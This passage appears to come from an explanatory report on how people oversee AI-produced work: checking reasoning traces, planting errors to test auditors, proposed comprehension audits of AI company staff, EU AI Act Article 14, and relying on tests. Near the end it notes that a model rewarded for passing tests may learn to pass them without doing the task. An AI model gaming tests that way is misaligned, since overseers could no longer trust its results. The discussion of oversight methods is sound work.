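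Checklists work best when they tell people exactly what to look for. The COBPeer form greatly improved detection of missing information in trial reports, while general checklists for software did little. An auditor can't list every way an argument might fail, but could be asked what each step relies on and where in the trace that was established. Self-explanation training teaches a similar habit. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave students a short booklet on explaining each line of a proof to themselves, and those students later understood new proofs better. The tests measured comprehension, so they don't show whether the training would help an auditor find a planted error.

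Assigning each reviewer a different range of steps in a trace covers more steps than letting each choose at random, as the earlier spot-check arithmetic showed. But it can miss errors that span two ranges, as when the model in Chen and colleagues' baseball trace later treated an uncertain figure as established. To catch such errors, reviewers would need at least a list of the claims that their range takes from earlier ranges.

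Slipping known errors into ordinary work can measure whether auditors are really reading, and it may keep them alert by making errors less rare. But measuring one person takes many planted errors. If an auditor catches 14 out of 20 (70%), their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The organization also has to include sound traces to count false alarms, and remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the work. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs people planted were harder to spot and more severe than the bugs people had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output.

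### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing whether staff at AI companies understand the research that AI does for them. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and is much like an oral exam. The staff must explain the design, how the code behaves, why they made the main choices and what the results show. They can use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. Each important part must be explained by someone on the staff, but no one person has to know everything. They don't have to explain model behavior that the field doesn't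 understand.

A failed audit would stop the company from releasing anything that depends on the work until the staff had fixed the problem, and repeated failures would bring wider restrictions. Individuals would not be punished, so they would have less reason to bluff. The auditors would judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned just before the meeting.

The proposal relies on sampling. If staff don't understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one piece they don't understand. If they don't understand 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognize a lack of understanding. If auditors recognize it only 70% of the time, they still have a good chance (96%) of finding at least one case in 17 audits when the rate is 25%. When the rate is 5%, they would need better clues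 about where to look.

Passing an audit like this without reading the work is harder than approving the work without reading it. Expecting an audit may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. But a reviewer can understand a piece of work and still miss its errors. Voevodsky understood his own lemma well enough to build a celebrated theory on it, and would surely have passed an oral exam on the proof, even though it contained a mistake. Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits, so it isn't known how often auditors would agree on a grade or how many errors reviewers would find while preparing.

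### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that human overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the systems. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

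The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for this duty. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article doesn't require an overseer to check any particular step of a system's reasoning. It comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They can do this by comparing the faces, without knowing how the system matched them, so even this rule only requires people to check the system's conclusion.

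A sign-off under such a law shows who accepted responsibility but, like a silent approval on GitHub, doesn't show that the person checked anything. Better evidence of checking would be that the person objected to a specific step, caught a planted error or answered an auditor's question well.

### When testing the result is better

Where tests are easy to run, there is a strong case for putting most of the effort into checking results. A test works the same way whether or not the trace is faithful, and it avoids the problem that human reviewers can get tired or defer to a confident explanation. If a faulty program has an even chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it will pass them all only about once in 1,000 times. No participant in the experiments on reading came close to that accuracy. Judging a model by its results also avoids training it to write reasoning that merely looks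 good.

The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. Ten tests of ordinary inputs may all miss a fault that appears only with unusual ones, just as ten reviewers may all miss the same error. Testing whether users can log in would not reveal that the program also writes their passwords to an error log. A model rewarded for passing tests may also learn to pass them without doing the task. Some results, such as whether a long-range forecast was right, arrive too late to help. Careful reading can also find more faults than testing, as it did for the professionals who checked short programs in Basili and Selby's study.

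People who rely on tests therefore still have to check the tests, just as people who use a proof assistant still have to check the theorem's statement. Someone has to judge whether the tests cover what matters and whether the model could cheat on them. A reviewer with limited time may do more good by reading the tests for an agent's code than by reading the agent's reasoning. Yet in Agarwal and colleagues' data, projects that sometimes skipped review skipped it far more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes.
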